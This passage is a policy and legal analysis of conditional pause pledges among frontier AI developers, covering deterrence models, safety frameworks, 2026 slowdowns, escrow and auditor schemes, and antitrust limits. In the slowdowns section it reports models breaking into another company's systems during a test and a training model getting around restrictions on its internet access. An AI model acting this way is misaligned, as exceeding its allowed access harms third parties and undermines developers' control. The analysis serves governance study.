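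Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to nearly 32 months, while doubling it would rule out a deal from the start. Gan calls his numbers illustrative, and the dates shouldn't be taken literally.

Gan's result is less encouraging for companies than for countries. When Gan gives the trailing country as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The big American developers seem closer to this case, since they use similar chips and, by Amodei's account, are rarely more than a few months apart. A twelve-month term like the one in the model pledge is shorter than Gan's 19 months, but companies this close together might have less time than that.

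### What companies did with earlier promises

Theory can show when it would be rational for a company to keep its pledge, but there is less evidence on whether companies do, because before 2026 no frontier developer had seriously discussed stopping if its rivals did.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No developer paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. No company had agreed to the request, so none of this broke a promise, but it shows how little a public appeal achieved when each developer expected the others to ignore it.

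Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle, whatever competitors were doing. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, narrowed that commitment. Anthropic now commits to delay development only while it has a significant lead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop even while its rivals raced, the kind of promise that incentives make hardest to keep. A pledge to stop only if rivals do would require less of the company, and the revised policy doesn't rule one out. But Anthropic rewrote the policy by itself, and nobody who had relied on the old version could hold the company to it. It could rewrite a conditional pause pledge in the same way if no government enforced it.

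OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. That last condition gives little protection if the other developer has almost no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would satisfy it. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

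In the same document, OpenAI promises that if a model reaches the level it calls Critical, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, and its leadership can accept or reject the advice of the internal group that applies it. A committee of the board oversees the decisions.

That promise was nearly tested in 2026. In August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and held up part of the work on it. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical designation and set out the safeguards the company would use. The threshold slowed OpenAI down, but the company itself decided when it had done enough.

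OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models reached the framework's thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That looks bad, though OpenAI had announced in the 2025 version that it would update the framework before any model became Critical, and it described the new safeguards as tougher. The rewrite may drop the clause about rivals, so anyone relying on that clause would need to check the new version.

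These two documents are fairly typical of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks, the policies where developers say what risks would make them hold back a model. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On halting development, the best company scored 50 percent and eight of the twelve scored 25 percent or less. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic.

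Much of the pledges' weakness comes from their wording. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as a pause, and often did not say clearly who had the final say. Several measured their own risk against what competitors were doing, which Stelling and colleagues thought could lower standards across the industry.

Nuclear power is a demanding standard for such a young industry. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would still have scored only 54 percent. The study also graded companies' documents rather than their conduct, and a company could behave better than its policy requires. Still, Anthropic, which had the highest overall score in December 2025, narrowed its pause commitment less than three months later.

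### The slowdowns of 2026

Several companies then slowed down, though no law required it. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good results on set tasks, and much of the recent progress comes from this stage. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards in smaller-scale training.

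The reasons were the early evidence about Astra and a security incident in July, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that meeting its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. OpenAI did not quantify the delays, but it estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

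Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not resume paused work until it met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

A broader halt followed in September, after a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own system to look for more gaps, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The halt lasted 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At the end of the month, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns.

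During the September incident, staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reported. For anyone planning a pause, this repair may matter more than the 11 days, because a developer with such a control can't easily claim that stopping is technically difficult.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He said the company would wait longer if the work wasn't good enough by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz,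 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. Each time Anthropic trains a frontier-advancing model, the staff who work on making its successors stronger must wait 14 days before using it. Tech Trenches notes that safety, security and alignment research are exempt. The wait probably slows the affected researchers only slightly, since they can keep using the previous model and go without the new model's improvements for just two weeks.

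#### Who could check

Outsiders learned of OpenAI's pauses from OpenAI. Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about Anthropic's delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Amodei did not mention anyone who checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model. Anthropic has begun admitting embedded evaluators, who could check both, but their access is of little use to other companies until they publish something.

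Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed that the company had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. This is better evidence of the delay than Anthropic's word alone. Tech Trenches believes some delay really occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The most credible evidence of a voluntary slowdown is therefore credible because of securities law.

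#### How investors reacted

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in August or September, so there was no stock market reaction to measure. Anthropic had been on the stock market for eleven days when Amodei published his essay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The delay probably explains little of the rise in Anthropic's share price. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about a delay of more than a month. The delay didn't interrupt sales either, as Anthropic had released new models three weeks earlier. At most, the share price shows that a short, partly expected delay caused no panic, which is weak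 evidence of how shareholders would react to a year without a new model.

#### How far these slowdowns resemble a pledge

These pauses prove that a frontier developer can stop important work for days or weeks without a government order. They are weaker evidence that it would keep a promise, because each company chose when to stop and when to resume, and neither had pledged to stop as part of a joint pause. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop, since another break-in would have hurt it as well as the victim, so it may have preferred stopping to carrying on during those weeks. A pledge is tested when the company would rather carry on. Six weeks is also only about a ninth of the twelve months in the model pledge.

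Anthropic seems willing to accept a wait roughly four to six times as long when a law binds its rivals too. It imposed a 14-day wait on itself, while Amodei asked Congress to impose 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Some of that gap may reflect caution about an untested rule, but competition is the more likely cause of most of it.

The most expensive restraint Anthropic claims to have shown came earlier. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic accepted a commercial loss without any promise from its rivals. But it only delayed a release, and a company can keep training during such a delay.

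### Promises that never fall due

Some critics think the conditions of such pledges will never be met. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

The criticism is right about pledges that take effect only if every rival signs, because a single holdout then releases everyone else. It is much weaker against a pledge that takes effect once the signatories hold 75 percent of capacity and include a list of named companies, but part of it still applies. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the condition will ever be met. By signing now, it gets good publicity and faces only a 5 percent chance of having to pause. A company that intends to cheat would sign on those terms as readily as one that intends to pause. A signature is therefore the weakest evidence of a company's intentions when the condition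 seems least likely to be met. It becomes better evidence as other companies join, and a company that starts finding fault with the text at that point probably never meant to keep its pledge.

Amodei partly answers this with an argument he calls the "Race to the Top". He accepts that competition can lower standards but thinks a responsible company can also raise them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and thinks it works best when the responsible company is in the lead.

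His evidence is his own experience of recruitment, which is hard to check, but the effect is plausible. In September, for example, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised the same within hours.

However, admitting inspectors is a small burden, and a company gains little by refusing when others have agreed. Pausing is expensive, and each company that pauses leaves more customers for one that doesn't. The temptation not to pause therefore grows as more companies join, and the pressure to imitate them would have to overcome it.

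Staff departures and bad publicity could still help in a pause by making cheating less profitable. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have publicly asked for help with a slowdown, and some of them might leave an employer caught training in secret. Suppose this cut T from 10 to 8 in the earlier example. The right-hand side of the condition would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, and the chance of a permanent lead at which no amount of patience is enough would rise from 50 to 67 percent. That is a substantial improvement, but it depends on staff finding out, and a company planning to cheat would tell as few of them as possible.

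Amodei doesn't claim that reputation is enough. In the same essay he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### Cars and chemicals

Older industries have made voluntary promises that researchers could later check against measurements. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter below the 1995 level of roughly 186 grams. The Japanese and Korean associations made similar promises for 2009.

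In 2008 the average new car in the European Union emitted about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre, which meant the industry had delivered roughly 70 percent of the cut it had promised. The Commission had already concluded that carmakers would miss their target, and in 2009 the EU passed a law requiring an average of 130 grams by 2015, with fines for manufacturers that exceeded their limits. The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early. These figures come from official laboratory tests, and emissions on the road fell by less.

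The carmakers had more reason to keep their pledge than AI companies would have with no government behind theirs. The Commission had warned that it would legislate if they failed, and anyone could look up the emissions of a new car. They still missed the target, possibly in part because the association never divided it among its members, so no individual manufacturer was in breach. A pledge that each AI developer signs separately avoids that problem.

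Fulfilling 70 percent of a pledge would also do much less good in a pause than in cutting emissions. When carmakers deliver most of a promised cut, most of the environmental benefit follows. But if developers holding 70 percent of the pledged capacity stop and the rest secretly continue, those who continue may take the lead with models that nobody else has examined.

Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, the year after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, accidents and other hazards, but for many years the association had no independent inspections or effective penalties.

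In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that American chemical companies in the Responsible Care programme were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside it. The most likely explanation is that membership improved a company's reputation whether or not it reduced its pollution.

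But in a companion study the same two researchers found that the programme had reduced accidents by roughly two thirds. Members seem to have followed the codes where doing so protected themselves. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on people elsewhere.

A pause could resemble either case, depending on what a company's leaders believe at the time. Just after its own models have broken into somebody's computers, a developer may think further training is likely to cause another accident, and it will probably keep a promise to stop. After six quiet months, with its safeguards repaired and a competitor rumoured to be cheating, the same developer may see the pause as a sacrifice it is making for everyone else's benefit. Pledges made after a frightening summer are therefore likely to be strongest in the first few weeks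 of a twelve-month pause.

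## Binding companies by contract and inspection, and the antitrust limits

A company that expects its resolve to fade can bind itself while it is still willing to pause. Standard legal tools can make it pay money if it breaks its pledge, or require someone else's permission before it trains a model. But competitors who promise each other to stop making something often break competition law, and the tools that bind a company most tightly also make that violation easiest to prove.

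### Coordinated pausing

The best-developed private scheme is *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or an outsider they hire, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, keeps it off the market, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and publishes no related research.
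3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, works out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold, which may be more demanding than the test that started the pause.

Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as a failure and how alike two models must be to count as "similar". Developers in their scheme promise to stop only if somebody's model fails a test, whereas the pause in the model pledge begins when enough developers have signed. Joining their scheme therefore adds nothing to coverage for a pause that starts on signatures, though a developer could sign up to both.

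The scheme comes in four versions.

| Version | What holds a developer to it | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | No one formally, though staff may blow the whistle | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
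| Required pausing | A law | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version to the voluntary one and think the law should eventually require pausing. Until then, they favour the mutual auditor as a compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept.

The signatories to a pausing agreement enforce it against one another by taking complaints to an independent arbitrator, who can order an offender to pay a penalty. Commercial arbitration often takes months, although the contract could appoint a standing panel and give it a deadline. In many countries it is difficult or impossible to force a company to do what it promised, so a developer could break the agreement and treat the penalty as a cost of the training run. Alaga and Schuett suggest making penalties large and tying them to revenue. That may not work in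 the United States, where courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the harm it is meant to cover. Nobody knows how to put a dollar figure on the harm that one company's secret training does to another.

With a mutual auditor, each developer lets the same outsider test its models and tell the other developers about failures. Each developer promises to stop when the auditor reports a failure at any of them, and to restart only with the auditor's permission. The auditor can send notices the day it finds a problem. But if a developer ignores a notice, the auditor has to sue or go to arbitration, and the other developers may have no contract to sue on. A company can also leave by ending its contract with the auditor.

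Companies could abuse such a scheme. A leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals. If each company hired its own auditor, a trailing developer might trigger one to catch up.

### Deposits, vetoes and company charters

Penalties are hard to collect from a company that has decided to cheat. Escrow solves this by having each signatory deposit money in advance with a bank or other neutral agent. The agent returns the money when the pause ends, or pays it out if the inspector certifies a breach. It needs no court order, so it could pay within days.

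The deposit has to be very large. Suppose a company would earn $20 billion more by training in secret than by pausing, and would keep this gain even if caught. If the inspector has a 60 percent chance of catching it, cheating loses money on average only if the deposit exceeds $20 billion / 0.6, or about $33 billion. If the chance is 20 percent, the deposit must exceed $100 billion. For comparison, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company that spends on that scale might be able to fund the deposit, but it would also lose a great deal if a pause left so many computers underused.

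Escrow can fail if a company disputes the inspector's certificate or decides that a permanent lead is worth more than its deposit. The contract also has to specify who receives forfeited money. If it goes to the other signatories, they can profit from accusing each other, so a fund for safety research would be a better recipient.

A veto prevents a breach instead of punishing it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories first to publish who inside them can stop a training run or a release, and then to sign contracts that give an outsider that power. The veto takes effect at once if a company's computers can't start a large training job without a digital key that the outsider holds. If the veto exists only on paper, the outsider has to ask a court for an injunction, which is slower. Either way, the company can try to train on machines that the arrangement doesn't cover, or wait for the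 contract to expire.

Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". A drafter could therefore ask for a drill, in which the outsider orders a halt to a real training run and times it. OpenAI's 35-second control would make such a drill easy to run, although OpenAI's own staff would normally use it.

Cloud companies could also enforce pauses, as *Coordinated Pausing* suggests, by writing them into their terms of service and cutting off customers who keep training during one. That would be quick, but it wouldn't restrain a developer such as Google that owns its data centres.

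The remaining private tool is the company's own governing document. For an American corporation, this is the certificate of incorporation, often called the charter, which limits what directors may do. (OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation.) A clause in the certificate could forbid frontier training during a pause. Shareholders could sue to enforce it, but rivals and the public normally couldn't. In an urgent case, a court can issue an injunction within weeks.

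The company could escape the clause by amending it. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, an amendment ordinarily requires a proposal from the board and a majority vote of shareholders, though the certificate of incorporation can require a larger majority. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, a clause that a simple majority could change would last only as long as he supported it. A company might also move its training to an affiliate that the clause doesn't cover.

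Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide from October 2026, lists directors' duties to shareholders among the risks of agreeing to slow down. A charter clause has an advantage over a contract here, because directors can defend a pause to shareholders much more easily if the company's charter requires it than if they promised it to a competitor.

### What an embedded evaluator can confirm

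All of these arrangements depend on someone detecting when a company cheats. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could do some of that work. Amodei said they would verify that the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

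Anthropic has already had METR researchers inside the company, but it reportedly redacted parts of their evidence. This matters because other signatories would have to rely on whatever the evaluators are free to publish. A drafter should ask who OpenAI's evaluators are, when they started and what they may disclose, because a promise to match Anthropic doesn't specify these things.

An evaluator working inside a company that says it has paused could compare the list of jobs running on the company's chips with the electricity its data centres use, read the training records, and question engineers. On the first day, the evaluator could also record a hash of each released model, which is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights that changes if any of them change. If the hashes still match a month later, the company is serving the same models. Alaga and Schuett propose this check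 to confirm that the model a developer releases is the one its auditor tested. The model pledge lets companies fix faults, so the evaluator would have to examine each fix and record a new hash.

Finding no violation is weaker evidence, because a company could rent computers in someone else's name or train at an affiliate abroad, and an evaluator at headquarters might never hear of it. Reinforcement learning is also hard to detect because the model spends much of its time writing answers, which uses the chips in much the same way as serving customers. To tell the two apart, the evaluator needs to see whether anyone uses the answers to update the model. Even full access would not reveal what researchers are working out on paper for when the pause ends.

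An evaluator who owes a company confidentiality can't reassure its competitors that it has stopped. The contract could let the evaluator publish a single finding each month: the company has stopped, it hasn't, or the evaluator couldn't tell. A finding this short also prevents competitors from learning one another's product plans, since sharing those plans would be a legal problem in itself.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal in the United States

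Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, whatever the defendants' reasons. A promise among rivals to stop developing and releasing new models looks very much like an agreement to restrict output.

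The Supreme Court explained the per se rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), saying that courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The case was about a plan that limited how many college football games could be televised. The Court applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, because sports teams have to agree on some things to hold a game at all, but it still found the plan unlawful.

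Supporters of a pause could ask for the same treatment. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks they would have at least a respectable argument if an independent auditor used objective tests. The comparison with football is strained, though, because two teams can't play without agreeing on the rules, while AI companies already sell models without any such agreement.

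Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and an industry could not argue otherwise in court. A company arguing that competition in AI was too dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

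Felstead acknowledges that a court might treat frontier AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from these companies. But he points out that a company's chief lawyer has to decide whether to risk years of litigation before any court has settled the question. Customers can sue for three times their losses. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

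His most important point for anyone drafting a pledge is that the terms of a workable pause would prove the agreement. Its commitments, notification duties, inspections and penalties establish both that the companies agreed and what they agreed to. Plaintiffs struggle to show this with ordinary cartels, which hide their agreements. In the model pledge, clause 3 makes each company's promise depend on its competitors' signatures, clause 4 appoints someone to check them all, and clause 7 releases everyone if one of them cheats. A plaintiff could attach the pledge to the complaint and would have little else to prove about the agreement.

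The legal risk depends on which version of coordinated pausing the companies choose. Felstead sees little risk in voluntary pausing but considerable risk in a contract among developers. Separate contracts with one auditor are easier to defend, but a failed test at one company would still reduce another company's output. A pause required by law would not be a conspiracy.

### Ways around the problem

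*Coordinated Pausing* advises companies to commit independently, without discussing their plans with each other. The law gives this approach some support, since competitors don't violate section 1 merely by watching one another and acting alike, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were decisions of this kind. If the leaders of several companies were frightened enough, each might stop after seeing the others stop, even without a contract.

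A conditional pledge fits badly into this defence because it depends on what competitors do. Courts also treat conduct that would be against a company's interest if it acted alone as a sign of a hidden agreement, and halting its most valuable research would be such conduct. Even an offer that nobody accepts can lead to legal action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, over remarks on a public earnings call that the agency considered an invitation to a rival to collude. A chief executive should speak to a lawyer before announcing that the company will stop if two named competitors do.

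Felstead finds a similar problem in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. If OpenAI promised only to stop competing with a project close to success, that could be its decision alone. But OpenAI also promises to assist the project, and the other company would presumably have to agree to the help, which could turn the arrangement into an agreement to limit output.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives companies some protection from antitrust law. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses for ventures that notify the government. The act probably covers companies that jointly test each other's models. It excludes agreements restricting the supply of products, so it probably doesn't cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending the act to cover pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

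The simplest answer is a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach a specified level of capability. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. If it passed, a drafter would count the law toward the threshold, and the companies' promises to each other would add little.

Some people in the industry doubt that antitrust law is much of a problem. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before working on safety. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, making the same point about talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September. They may well be right about those talks. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the companies seemed to be discussing cooperation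 on safety rather than a wider agreement to slow or halt development. Companies that share a test for dangerous behaviour can still release what they like, which they couldn't do under a pause.

In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The request suggests that the companies were not confident the law already allowed one.

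### What the agencies and Congress have done

In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department issued joint guidelines on when competitors could work together. The guidelines included "safety zones" for groups with no more than 20 percent of a market, and for joint research that faced at least three independent rival efforts. A pause meant to cover 75 percent of frontier capacity would have been too large for the first zone and probably would not have qualified for the second. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them.

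In 2026 the US antitrust agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to address AI safety specifically. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that the main harm from legal uncertainty is the projects that companies never begin, which regulators cannot see. By October the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

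Officials have welcomed questions but shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests, and accused AI companies of seeking rules that would keep out challengers. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it, but he added that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, a view that would make a joint pause harder to defend.

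Woodward also alluded to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies reassured companies sharing information about cyberattacks. Mondaq notes that the statement covers technical warnings and doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Companies can ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it intends to sue over a specific plan. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or such letters, and one hoped for prompt replies. Another objected to weighing safety against competition, citing *Professional Engineers* and warning that advocates of other social causes would soon ask for the same treatment. A letter would help but would not be enough, because private plaintiffs could still sue and a later administration could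 change its position.

A bill in Congress comes closer to covering a pause. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in July 2026. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) quotes supporters including Google. One trade association quoted there listed the risks the bill covers as cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; and foreign adversaries.

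The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) describes the protection as an affirmative defence for companies that collaborate in good faith, exclusively to address such a risk. A company could still be sued, and would then have to prove in court that it met these conditions.

Whether the bill would protect a pause depends on how courts read it. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, says that companies could coordinate "limited delays or restrictions" after giving the Justice Department written notice, and that courts could stop conduct that harmed competition. Representative Bob Latta's related House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, mentions reducing security risks "via delaying". Two companies that postponed a model after it broke into somebody's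 computers would have a good case under wording like this. A twelve-month halt to all frontier training, triggered by a count of signatures, would be much harder to call limited. Companies hoping to rely on the bill should name the risk that justifies their pause and explain its length.

The bill's best chance in 2026 was the annual defence bill. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption there earlier in the year, and Bloomberg also reported that the Banks–Schiff proposal was part of it. But PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* described resistance from legislators, regulators and smaller technology companies. At the start of December, members of Congress were still arguing over what the final defence bill should contain (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November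 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Congress doesn't pass the exemption, either in that bill or separately, the proposal lapses in early January, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses takes over, and its sponsors would have to start again.

### The European Union

Companies that sell in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, wherever they train their models. The article prohibits and voids agreements that restrict competition. *Coordinated Pausing* warns that developers could violate it by jointly committing to pause, or even by discussing their plans to pause with each other. The European Commission can fine a company that violates it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

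Article 101 has an exception that section 1 lacks. An agreement is lawful if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in the market. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient machines. It considered both the environmental benefit and buyers' savings on electricity.

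That precedent is more encouraging than anything in American law, because the manufacturers had openly agreed, for the public good, to stop making something. But they went on competing to sell better machines. An AI pause would stop companies from developing better models, so its supporters would have to show that competition over price and service among existing models was enough. They would also have to argue that delaying technology promotes progress. A pause limited to models that had failed a safety test would fit the exception more easily than a general pause.

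### More binding pledges carry more legal risk

A drafter who gives more credit to more binding pledges will tend to give the most to those most likely to be illegal. Companies that slow down separately run little legal risk, but none has promised anything that a drafter could count in advance. A clause in one company's certificate binds that company without involving a competitor, provided the clause wasn't part of a bargain. Separate contracts with a shared auditor commit companies to more but also carry more legal risk. A contract among developers, with inspections and penalties, is the most binding on paper and carries the most legal risk.

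A contract to pause may also be less binding than it looks. American courts won't order a company to do what the Sherman Act forbids, and a European court would have to treat a prohibited agreement as void. A signatory that wanted to resume training could therefore argue that the pause was an unlawful cartel, refuse to pay the penalty and demand its deposit back, and it might win. Until someone with authority has cleared such a contract, a drafter should hesitate to give it much more weight than a well-worded public promise.

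Careful drafting can reduce the antitrust risk. The pledge should cover training, not prices or customers, the inspector should pass on as little information as possible, and signatories shouldn't punish companies that refuse to join. Their lawyers will probably still want the pledge to take effect only after the Justice Department has said in writing that it won't challenge the pause, or after Congress has passed an exemption that covers it. With that condition, the pledge adds nothing to coverage until the department or Congress acts, even though much of the appeal of company pledges was that they could come before a government was ready.

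## What the host government adds and what it can undo

A letter from the Justice Department would only permit a pause. The host government can also enforce a company's pledge, extend the same duty to developers that made no pledge, or override the pledge by pressing the company to continue. In the United States, state law already enforces pledges to a limited extent, but the law that would extend the duty to other developers exists only in outline. The federal government has threatened to compel an AI company at least once.

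### Enforcing what a company has published

California, New York and the European Union regulate the safety frameworks that developers publish, and general laws against deceiving customers and investors also apply. None of these laws contains a provision on conditional pauses, so a drafter has to work out how they would apply to one that a company wrote into its own documents.

| Law | Must a company follow its own policy? | Penalty | How quickly can it change the policy? |
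|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if it is a large developer | Up to $1 million per violation | At once, publishing the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act | Indirectly, through a code of practice | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At once, giving regulators the new version within five working days |
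| US consumer-deception law | Only if breaking it misleads customers | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking the order | At once, if it tells customers |
| US securities law | Only if its statements mislead investors | Damages and fines with no fixed ceiling | At once, if it tells investors |

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million to follow their published frameworks. The requirement doesn't cover a start-up that trains large models but has little revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a competitor that stopped training because it trusted a developer's framework cannot.

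Suppose a company copies the model pledge's promise to stop into its California framework, and the pause starts on 1 June. On 2 June its board deletes the promise, and on 3 June the company resumes training. It has until 2 July to publish the new framework and explain the change. Unless it told somebody in the meantime that it was still pausing, it has probably complied with SB 53, even though its rivals may have paused for a month while it trained.

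The company should therefore copy the notice period too. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer will update it, so a promise of 120 days' public notice belongs there. If the company ignored that promise, the attorney general could reasonably argue that it had broken its own framework, though this argument is untested.

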